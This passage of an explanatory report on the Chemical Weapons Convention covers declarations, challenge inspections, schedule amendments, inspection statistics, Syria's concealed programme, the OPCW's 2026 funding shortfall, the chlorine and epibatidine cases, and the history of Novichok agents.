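Suppose a chemical company has two plants on one site. The first makes 120 tonnes a year of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. The second makes 600 tonnes a year of an unscheduled organic solvent that contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

1. The triethanolamine exceeds 30 tonnes, so the company must declare it. The declaration names the chemical, puts the output in the range of 30 to 200 tonnes, and gives the purpose of production.
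2. The triethanolamine does not exceed 200 tonnes, so the Schedule 3 rules do not open the site to routine inspection.
3. The solvent exceeds 200 tonnes, so the company must also declare the site as one that makes unscheduled organic chemicals. It gives the output as under 1,000 tonnes and does not have to name the solvent.
4. Passing 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals also opens the site to inspection, so the OPCW may select it.

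Inspectors can visit the site because of the solvent, even though triethanolamine is the scheduled chemical. They would focus on the solvent plant. They could ask to see other parts of the site to resolve an ambiguity, but they would have to agree the extent of that access with the inspected country.

If the company raised its triethanolamine output to 250 tonnes, the site would become open to inspection under the Schedule 3 rules as well. The company would also have to add up the triethanolamine made by every plant on the site. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give the example of three plants that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. All three need an entry in the declaration because their expected total exceeds 30 tonnes.

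The British form has three boxes for the purpose of production: immediate use in another process on the site, storage or use there as an intermediate, and supply to other industries. These answers describe where the chemical goes next, but the purpose test depends on its intended final use, which may be several sales later.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections are based on declarations, so they cannot lead inspectors to a site that a government has hidden. Challenge inspections can reach such a site because the accusing state chooses the location under Article IX, reprinted in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state can request one based on a suspicion about an unscheduled chemical.

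The detailed procedure is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General. It identifies the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in this decision.
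3. The Director-General informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours.
5. If the two sides disagree about where the perimeter runs, they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate. After that the state's version stands, but it must enclose the whole area that the accuser asked for.
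6. The state must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

With the minimum notice, a state could have up to five days between learning of an inspection and letting inspectors into an undeclared site. The drafters tried to limit what the state could do in that time. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can monitor the exits, inspect departing vehicles under agreed conditions, and take samples of air, soil and effluent. They cannot search people or personal passenger vehicles leaving the site.

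Once inspectors are inside a site, "managed access" lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose.

The state may also restrict the analysis of samples to testing for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. This weakens challenge inspections in one of the cases where they are most needed, because the analysis would not identify an unscheduled chemical that a state is accused of making into a weapon.

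A state that withholds something from inspectors must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is unrelated to the accusation, and it may not use managed access to conceal a violation. The inspectors also report how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments would learn that a state had obstructed the inspection even if it kept the chemical's identity secret.

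No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so nobody knows how well one would work. Members must name the airports or other points of entry that inspectors would use, but 51 had not done so.

A member can take the milder step of asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply. This gets the other government's account of events but does not put inspectors on the site. If the answer is inadequate, the member can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. France and other members made a joint request of this kind on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Britain told the Council at its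 111th session that Russia must answer questions put to it under the same procedure, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

### How members change a schedule

Members can add, move or remove a chemical under a simplified procedure in Article XV (reprinted in *Article XV Amendments* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Any member may propose a change. The Director-General then has 60 days to evaluate its consequences, and the Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days after the Director-General receives the proposal.

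The members then have 90 days to object to the Council's recommendation. If nobody objects, the change is approved or rejected as the Council recommended, without a vote. A single objection sends the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, which decides at its next session, so one government can delay a change but cannot defeat it by objecting alone.

An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If every step takes the maximum time allowed and nobody objects, the process lasts about a year.

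Once adopted, a change to the schedules under the simplified procedure binds every member, including those that opposed it, but an amendment to the articles takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified or accepted it. Members cannot use the simplified procedure to change the part of the Verification Annex that governs challenge inspections. The schedules are therefore much easier to revise than the rules for challenge inspections, which are meant to cover what the schedules miss.

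Members have also used the procedure to correct a rule that caused trouble. Saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, has medical uses in tiny amounts, but the 30-day notice applied to every transfer. Since 31 October 1999, a country has been able to send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes if it notifies the OPCW by the time of the transfer, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

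OPCW guidance (2020) sets out the declarations required when a chemical is added to Schedule 1, as the Novichok agents were. For example, a government planning a new facility to make such a chemical must describe the facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins there.

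## What declarations and inspections have found and missed

The Convention's clearest success is the destruction of the weapons that members declared. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), members declared 70,494 tonnes of weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals and destroyed them under inspection, except for about three tonnes withdrawn for permitted purposes. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Members also destroyed about 1,800 tonnes of weapons based on other chemicals and more than 417,000 unfilled munitions and other items. Fourteen states declared 97 weapons plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses.

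Eight states declared stockpiles, but the OPCW names only seven. The eighth asked for secrecy, so the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its annual report. Much of the inspection record is also confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the agency's summaries.

Verifying the destruction of a declared stock is relatively easy because the owner shows inspectors where it is. The declared totals leave out anything the owner kept back, as Syria did with some of its weapons.

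### Industry inspections

Most inspections now take place at civilian chemical plants (200 of 229 in 2024). The table combines the 2024 figures with the 2025 figures from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share of sites | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 11 |
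| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 130 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 200 |

At the 2024 pace, inspectors would reach each Schedule 2 site about once in five and a half years, and each site in the unscheduled category about once in 32 years. Sites are selected partly at random, so the real intervals vary. If every site in the unscheduled category had the same independent chance of inspection each year, about 27 per cent would get at least one visit in a decade.

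Some sites have plants in more than one category. Once inspectors have visited such a site under one set of industry rules, the OPCW counts it as already inspected when it draws Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites for inspection, which makes another visit less likely.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

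Inspectors seldom take samples for analysis. They took them on six of the 200 visits in 2024, compared with 11 in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. They completed six sampling missions in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). On visits without sampling, they relied on what they could see and what the company told or showed them.

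The 2024 visits produced no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that remain after an inspection. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, but the public summary does not describe them. In 108 cases, more than half the total, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Because of errors in declarations, three teams went to plants that were not subject to inspection.

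Trade declarations are less reliable. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in quantities above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of these, or 70 per cent. Members had agreed in 2008 on what counts as an import, so confusion over that word can't fully explain the discrepancies. Reporting was much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, whose transfers require advance notice. The sending and receiving countries both reported 28 of the 29 transfers.

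A discrepancy may come from a typing error, a shipment sent in one year and received in the next, or a diversion to a weapons programme. The published totals do not separate these causes. With hundreds of discrepancies a year, a real diversion would be easy to overlook.

### What a clean record can show

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Inspections may deter companies and governments from misusing declared plants, or anyone making weapons may do it somewhere else. The figures fit both explanations because they measure only declared activity.

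Governments declare more than 5,000 industrial sites, and when inspectors visit one, they usually find roughly what the government declared. These results are useful for understanding the legal chemical industry, but they are weak evidence about secret weapons work.

In November 2025 Arias listed documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. In each country, the weapons came to international attention through their use on people rather than through factory inspections.

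### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years, although the OPCW trains its inspectors for them.

Members have chosen milder procedures, which do not put inspectors on the territory of an unwilling state. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan to clarify allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war. Sudan replied, and a dialogue followed under the Executive Council. Ukraine asked for three technical assistance visits, in which OPCW teams received battlefield samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected. Laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from all three visits.

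Arias told the Council in March 2026 that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in a situation like Sudan's.

Political risk probably explains much of this reluctance. An accuser may have to reveal what its spies have learned. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can call the result proof of innocence, even if it moved the weapons beforehand. But a tool that no government has used in 28 years cannot be much of a deterrent.

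Syria seemed an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection, since the OPCW reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The Executive Council had given inspectors special powers there, which reduced the need for a challenge inspection, but the inspectors did not find the hidden weapons with them.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under Russian and American pressure, to avoid air strikes by the United States and its allies. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons afterwards. Some of the attacks involved chlorine.

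The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team investigated what Syria's declaration had omitted by questioning Syrian officials, visiting sites and taking samples. During the 27th round of talks, in May 2024, the team met Syrian experts, visited three declared sites and collected eight samples (OPCW, 2024).

When the team found a gap or contradiction, the OPCW listed it as an "outstanding issue" until Syria explained it satisfactorily. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had listed 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

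Under this pressure, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work with six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. Other questions remained open. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a branch of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a government institute they were supposed to inspect regularly. Six years later, they still did not have enough information to resolve the issue.

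The team could show that the declaration was wrong by comparing it with samples and documents, but it could not find everything that was missing. Finding a hidden bomb requires access to the right building or a witness who is willing to talk.

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later, Arias became the first Director-General to visit Damascus, and the new government let in OPCW teams. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported that it had "no doubt" that the previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the extent of their programme.

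By March 2026, OPCW teams had visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. They had collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents, and Syria had handed over another 50,000 pages. One sample contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from a different site showed signs of nerve agents. The OPCW also began a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026).

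Even a cooperative government could not always preserve the evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, were at a military base near Aleppo. The base was too dangerous to visit, so the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to secure the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later, they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw components at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

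Fighting elsewhere in the region then put further site visits on hold, according to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The biggest discovery came in May, after the visits resumed. An OPCW team found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias in July 2026, gave members more detail in a speech that November, which Ibrahim (2026) covered for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. She said that the find included 42 aerial bombs, that Syria had declared them, and that inspectors had verified their complete destruction in August. It was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November a team had also identified what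 it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

Koblentz gave a different account in a September letter, writing that Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found in May. Both accounts could be right if the find included more than the 42 bombs.

The OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Under the 2021 decision that suspended its rights, members were to restore them once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed a set of required measures. Syria had not completed them by November 2025, and 19 issues were still open in March 2026. The members instead cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). They had good reason to distinguish the new government from Assad's, but their decision was not a finding that Syria's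 declaration was complete.

Adding chemicals to the schedules would not have prevented this failure, because Assad's government lied about things it plainly had to declare, such as munitions and a production facility.

### The case for and against routine inspections

Routine inspections are meant to make it harder to divert chemicals from legitimate industry, a more modest purpose than finding a hidden arsenal. A manager who wanted to supply a weapons programme from a declared plant would have to falsify records, keep colleagues quiet and risk a visit from inspectors. Even rare visits make diversion harder, though nobody has measured by how much.

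Inspections also keep the chemical industry engaged with the treaty. Companies have to know which rules apply to them, and national officials have to stay in contact with those companies to prepare declarations. Without that contact, a government would find it harder to notice an unusual order or trace a chemical after an attack.

Better evidence supports a third benefit, that regular work maintains skills needed in a crisis. In 2024 OPCW staff spent 2,223 inspector days on industry inspections and 820 on non-routine missions. At the end of that year the agency could use 30 approved laboratories for environmental samples and 18 for biomedical ones. Laboratories from this network analysed the samples from Ukraine.

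Critics object that this effort targets listed chemicals that attackers no longer use. Chlorine and CS are not on any schedule. 137 states have declared that they hold riot control agents, which the OPCW has no right to inspect routinely. Arias warned in November 2025 that scientific progress was making it possible to produce toxic chemicals "without any verification by the Secretariat", and urged members to treat this as a priority.

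But attackers have still used some listed chemicals. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State fired sulphur mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, at least 11 of whom had symptoms consistent with exposure to the agent.

In 2024, sites in the unscheduled category received 137 of the 200 visits and just over half of the inspector days. The criticism that inspections focus on scheduled chemicals applies better to what inspectors look for at these sites, mainly Schedule 1 chemicals, than to where they spend their time.

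If attackers have moved to unlisted chemicals because the listed ones are too closely watched, the schedules have partly worked, and relaxing the checks could bring the old agents back. The inspections are achieving much less if attackers moved because unlisted chemicals are cheap and easy to get. Inspection statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain no information about attackers' choices.

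### The funding crisis of 2026

In September 2026, Koblentz, of George Mason University, and 18 other experts wrote to Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, that the United States owed the OPCW $17 million for 2026, about a fifth of the organization's annual budget (letter published in Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). The United States had voted for that budget the year before. In October, Koblentz warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

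The agency's reserve fund covers at most about five weeks of work, and the agency had already used it up in October 2025 because several members paid late. According to the letter, the agency's financial advisers warned in July 2026 that it might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections by mid-August.

By late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, Reuters reported (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Dallafior told staff the agency would pause operational activities in December.

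The shortage threatens an inspection programme already in difficulty. In March Arias had warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the agency from completing its 210 planned industry inspections. Governments can still submit declarations during a pause, but they have less reason to make them accurate if no inspectors are coming to check.

The work in Syria is even more vulnerable to funding shortfalls, because members decided to pay for most of it through voluntary contributions outside the regular budget. Deutsch reported that the OPCW might have to suspend the destruction of munitions there. That would interrupt the search just after inspectors found suspected weapons equipment, and when the government in Damascus is finally letting them look.

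## Attacks with chemicals that are on no schedule

The toxic chemicals chlorine and epibatidine are on none of the three schedules. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian military helicopters dropped chlorine on several towns during the civil war. Five European governments say that epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. Scientists knew of both substances long before the attacks, so the two cases test whether the ban works for unscheduled chemicals.

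### Why chlorine is not on a schedule

Chlorine is on no schedule because the negotiators did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and because the world makes too much of it to inspect. Its industrial uses alone would not have kept it off, since phosgene also has industrial uses and is on Schedule 3.

Putting chlorine on Schedule 3 would probably not have protected anyone in Syria, because inspectors do not check the waterworks and factories that buy Schedule 3 chemicals. The attackers used pressurised gas cylinders, and even a government at war has a legitimate reason to own cylinders of chlorine. The Schedule 1 rules would cover users too, but their one-tonne limit is too low for a large city to treat its water.

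### How the OPCW came to name attackers

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had that mandate until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the UN Security Council. On 27 June 2018 the Convention's members told the OPCW's Secretariat to identify the perpetrators, and an Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later.

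The team investigates attacks that the mission has confirmed or considers likely and on which the joint body reached no final conclusion. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, based on a sufficient and reliable body of information. International commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require. As the team explains in its report on the town of Douma, OPCW (2023), it is not a court and cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has violated the Convention. Its reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it passes information to a UN body that prepares case files for courts.

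By January 2026 the team had published five reports on seven attacks. Two involved sarin and one involved sulphur mustard, both Schedule 1 chemicals. The other four involved chlorine, and the team attributed them all to Syrian air force helicopters.

| Chlorine attack | People harmed | Attribution published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | 35 injured, dozens more affected | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |
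| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | At least 30 affected | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | 12 with symptoms, no deaths | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 43 killed, dozens more affected | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |

The Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that chlorine was very likely used at Ltamenah and likely used at Saraqib, and had found reasonable grounds to believe it was used at Kafr Zeita and Douma.

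The attacks followed much the same method. At Ltamenah a cylinder went through the roof of the hospital. At Saraqib a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder on a residential district, according to Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine 2018 attack* (2021). The helicopter belonged to the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit that the team also held responsible for Kafr Zeita and Douma. At Kafr Zeita a yellow cylinder struck a system of caves. Arias, then the Director-General, presented the Kafr Zeita finding to the Council in March 2026 and spoke of "a pattern of use of chemical weapons" by the former government, according to the OPCW text of his speech.

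None of the investigators had to decide whether chlorine was on a list, because the purpose test applied either way.

### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma was the deadliest and most disputed. It happened during a government offensive to retake the city from rebels. Western powers blamed Assad's government and bombed Syrian military sites within a week, before OPCW inspectors reached the scene.

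The New Arab's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma in 2018* reported that the inspectors eventually took more than 100 samples from about seven sites. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical containing "reactive chlorine" as a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* noted that the mission found evidence of tampering at the site. The mission could not name a culprit, but independent analysts thought some of the details it reported were consistent with an air attack, and no rebel group in Syria had aircraft.

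The Investigation and Identification Team concluded that between 19:10 and 19:40 at least one helicopter from Dumayr airbase dropped two yellow cylinders. One hit the roof of a three-storey residential building and burst. Chlorine spread through the building in very high concentrations and killed 43 people, all of whom the team could name. The other cylinder broke into an empty apartment and leaked slowly, mildly affecting the people who arrived first.

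Syria and Russia maintained that rebels had staged the scene. A leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, supported this claim in 2019. Henderson thought it more probable that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. If he were right, the case against the air force would fail, whatever the chemical tests showed.

The team therefore tested the staging theory against the chemical data and examined other ways the cylinders could have arrived. It ran trial drops, modelled the cylinders' fall and the spread of the gas, and reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also followed up scenarios suggested by Syria and other states, but the OPCW reports that the team could not obtain "any concrete information supporting them". The physical tests are the most useful part of the team's answer because they do not depend on witnesses from a rebel-held city.

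The investigation's one real weakness was that Syria never let the team visit the buildings, so the team had to rely on samples, photographs and measurements that others had collected. It is hard to give the Syrian government's objection to this much credit, since the government created the problem and was obliged by the Convention and a Security Council resolution to cooperate. Arias referred to "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025).

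The Kafr Zeita report is a useful check on the earlier ones because the government that replaced Assad's gave the team access to Syrian territory and to original documents about the attack. The team again found the Tiger Forces responsible. The new government has a motive to blame its predecessor, but it is now much less plausible that all four findings resulted from investigating at a distance.

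Russia also objects on legal grounds. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council in October 2025 that any effort to identify perpetrators "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention" and that the 2018 decision broke the treaty's rules, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). The members who supported the decision relied on Article VIII, which requires the Conference to oversee how states carry out the Convention and review whether they comply. The Conference would find it hard to review compliance without asking who carried out an attack. Russia's legal objection is also limited to who may investigate, and does not address how the cylinders got onto the roofs.

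The members took away Syria's vote in April 2021, days after the Saraqib report and more than three years after the attack itself. The Fact-Finding Mission was still preparing a report on another 16 incidents in March 2026.

### The evidence that epibatidine killed Navalny

Navalny, who had survived a poisoning with a Novichok agent in 2020, died on 16 February 2024 in an Arctic penal colony while serving a 19-year sentence. Russian authorities said he became ill after a walk and died of natural causes, according to *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* (Lawless, 2026).

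On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that Navalny had been murdered with a toxin. Their national laboratories had analysed samples from him and "conclusively confirmed the presence of epibatidine", according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). The governments were slightly less certain about the cause of death, calling poisoning "highly likely" given the substance's toxicity and the reported symptoms. They held Russia responsible because Navalny died in its custody.

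If the laboratories are right, an innocent explanation is hard to find. The frog does not live in Russia, and Arias told the Council that it stops producing the toxin outside its natural environment. European scientists suspect that the poison came from a laboratory. Chemists began making epibatidine in the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but according to Arias they gave up on it as a drug because the margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. The Czech Republic (2026) told the Council that no "plausible benign explanation" existed for the toxin's presence.

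But the whole case depends on laboratory work that outsiders cannot check. The joint statement contains no test data and does not explain how the samples left Russia. *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, says that somebody smuggled them abroad. Five governments endorsed the result, which is good evidence, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had no reason to question it. This is still weaker than the public evidence about Navalny's poisoning in 2020, when the OPCW confirmed the agent itself.

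Russia denied the allegations. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said she would comment once she had seen the test results and chemical formulas, and the Russian embassy in London called the accusation "necro-propaganda". Tarabrin sent the OPCW a formal note rejecting the "absurd insinuations", but said Russia was open to an expert discussion based on facts, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026).

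The demand for test results is reasonable. Russia's own account is less so, at least as Korczynski (2026), Germany's deputy ambassador to the OPCW, described it in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*. He said that the Russian delegation had blamed Western secret services for the poisoning, an accusation that contradicts the claim that Navalny died of natural causes.

### A toxin under two treaties

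Russia also argued that the OPCW should not be discussing epibatidine at all. The Russian note claimed that the substance falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and that toxins belong only under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), the legal scholar Barry de Vries explains why this is wrong. A toxin comes from a living organism, but it is still a chemical and harms people through its chemical action on the body, which is all Article II requires of a toxic chemical. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, so a toxin made in a laboratory falls under both treaties too. The biological treaty does not expressly ban the use of toxins, but its members declared in 1996 that using them would in effect violate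 it.

Arias reached the same conclusion in a letter to the five governments on 2 March 2026. He said it made no difference whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He pointed out that ricin and saxitoxin, both made by living organisms, are on Schedule 1.

Those two entries weaken Russia's position, because they show that the negotiators did not reserve toxins for the biological treaty. The Annex on Chemicals also rules out a possible Russian reply, that the Convention covers only the toxins it lists.

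Epibatidine can qualify as a chemical weapon under Article II even though it would make a poor weapon of war, because the definition does not depend on military usefulness. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that it was too difficult and expensive to produce for the battlefield, although any toxic chemical can formally fall under the Convention.

### Why the five governments went to The Hague

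In their joint statement, the governments accused Russia of violating both treaties, but they complained only to the OPCW. De Vries attributes this to the Biological Weapons Convention having no inspection or compliance system. Its members can hold voluntary consultations or complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia itself took accusations about American biological programmes in Ukraine to the Security Council, which rejected them.

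Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* suggests another possible reason. A complaint to the Security Council has to include all possible evidence, so Russia would have seen what the Europeans had and perhaps learned how they got it. Both explanations could be true, and the governments have not said which mattered more.

De Vries argues that going to the OPCW made an international investigation more likely. That is probably true, but the agency has much weaker powers over Russia than those it used in Syria. The 2018 decision required the Secretariat to identify perpetrators only in Syria. Arias reminded the Council in March 2026 that a similar system for any other country would need a new decision by the members. If the members found Russia in violation, they could suspend some of its rights in the OPCW, but only the Security Council could impose binding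 measures, where Russia's veto would again apply.

### What has happened at the OPCW since

On 5 March 2026 the five governments requested clarification under Article IX. The Council's chairperson sent their request to Russia the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The Council discussed the case at its meeting the following week. France spoke for the five, and Russia replied as an observer because it has no seat on the Council.

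Korczynski went further at the meeting, saying the poisoning showed that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, in addition to the one for Novichok agents. The published evidence is not enough to show this. A toxin in one man's body implies that somebody could obtain it, but it does not establish how much they had, where it came from, or whether a standing programme produced it.

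The Council decided to keep the matter under review. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia's formal answer is dated 13 March, within the ten-day limit. On 4 May, France sent the Council another letter about the request and Russia's answer, and the OPCW circulated that letter to its members.

That letter came 60 days after the original request. If a question is still open after 60 days, the states that asked it can call for a special session of the Council and then, if necessary, of all the members. The Moscow Times (2021) described these steps when a group of countries put similar questions to Russia about the 2020 poisoning.

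Russia's later statements have been more general. In July Tarabrin denied that Russia refused to cooperate with the OPCW and said it provided all clarifications on time, according to РИА Новости's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy ambassador, Azar Dzhioev, said the countries accusing Russia of violations had no convincing evidence and were manipulating the facts, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026).

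### Investigation after the harm

Routine verification gave no warning of either kind of attack, and adding the two chemicals to the schedules might not have helped. Ricin and saxitoxin have always been on Schedule 1, but a state that made either for a murder would not declare the laboratory.

Blum doubts that a challenge inspection would achieve much in Navalny's case, because the Russians could easily remove any traces before the inspectors arrived.

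A more promising step would be for the OPCW to test the samples itself. FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, urged the five governments to request a technical assistance visit so that the agency could verify their claims. Germany supplied samples from Navalny in 2020, and the OPCW confirmed the Novichok agent in them. New tests would not need Russia's consent, since the governments that ran the earlier ones could hand over whatever material they have left. A positive result would meet Zakharova's demand for evidence, although it would not establish who gave Navalny the poison.

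That question is much harder to answer for Navalny's death than for the attack in Douma. In Douma, the attackers left two large cylinders and damaged buildings, dozens of witnesses survived, and outsiders could photograph the city by satellite. Navalny died in a prison, and the state accused of killing him controls the building, the guards and the medical records.

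## New nerve agents and the only change to the schedules

Unlike chlorine and epibatidine, Novichok agents came from a secret government programme. The schedules omitted them even though some of the governments negotiating the convention knew they existed.

### Why the first schedules left them out

"Novichok", Russian for "newcomer", refers to several families of nerve agents from a Soviet programme called Foliant, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). Like sarin, they block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to function. Former Soviet weapons scientists say the work began in the 1970s at Shikhany, the main Soviet centre for chemical weapons research. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

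Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz say the governments did not try to include the agents in the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing the world's attention to a new class of nerve agents. The article cites no document for these motives, but they are plausible. Diplomats often raised the second concern when they discussed the schedules in 2018 and 2019.

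The purpose test spared these governments a choice between revealing the agents and leaving them legal, because it banned them without naming them.

This secrecy left the OPCW with very little information. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published chemical structures in a book in the late 2000s, but other publications gave different ones. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle's 2022 study for UNIDIR, reports that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 but could not confirm any of the claims with the information it had. In May 2018 the Director-General asked the Board to look again. It still found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, what equipment would detect them, or how doctors should treat victims.

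The Director-General also asked member states for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents that Russian officials had cited as signs that Western states might have invented Novichok agents. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, found that the documents could not support that allegation.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, before defecting to Britain. The nerve agent also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. All four survived.

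Almost four months later, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a perfume bottle that her partner, Charlie Rowley, had found. She fell ill within 15 minutes and died on 8 July. Rowley spent time in hospital but survived.

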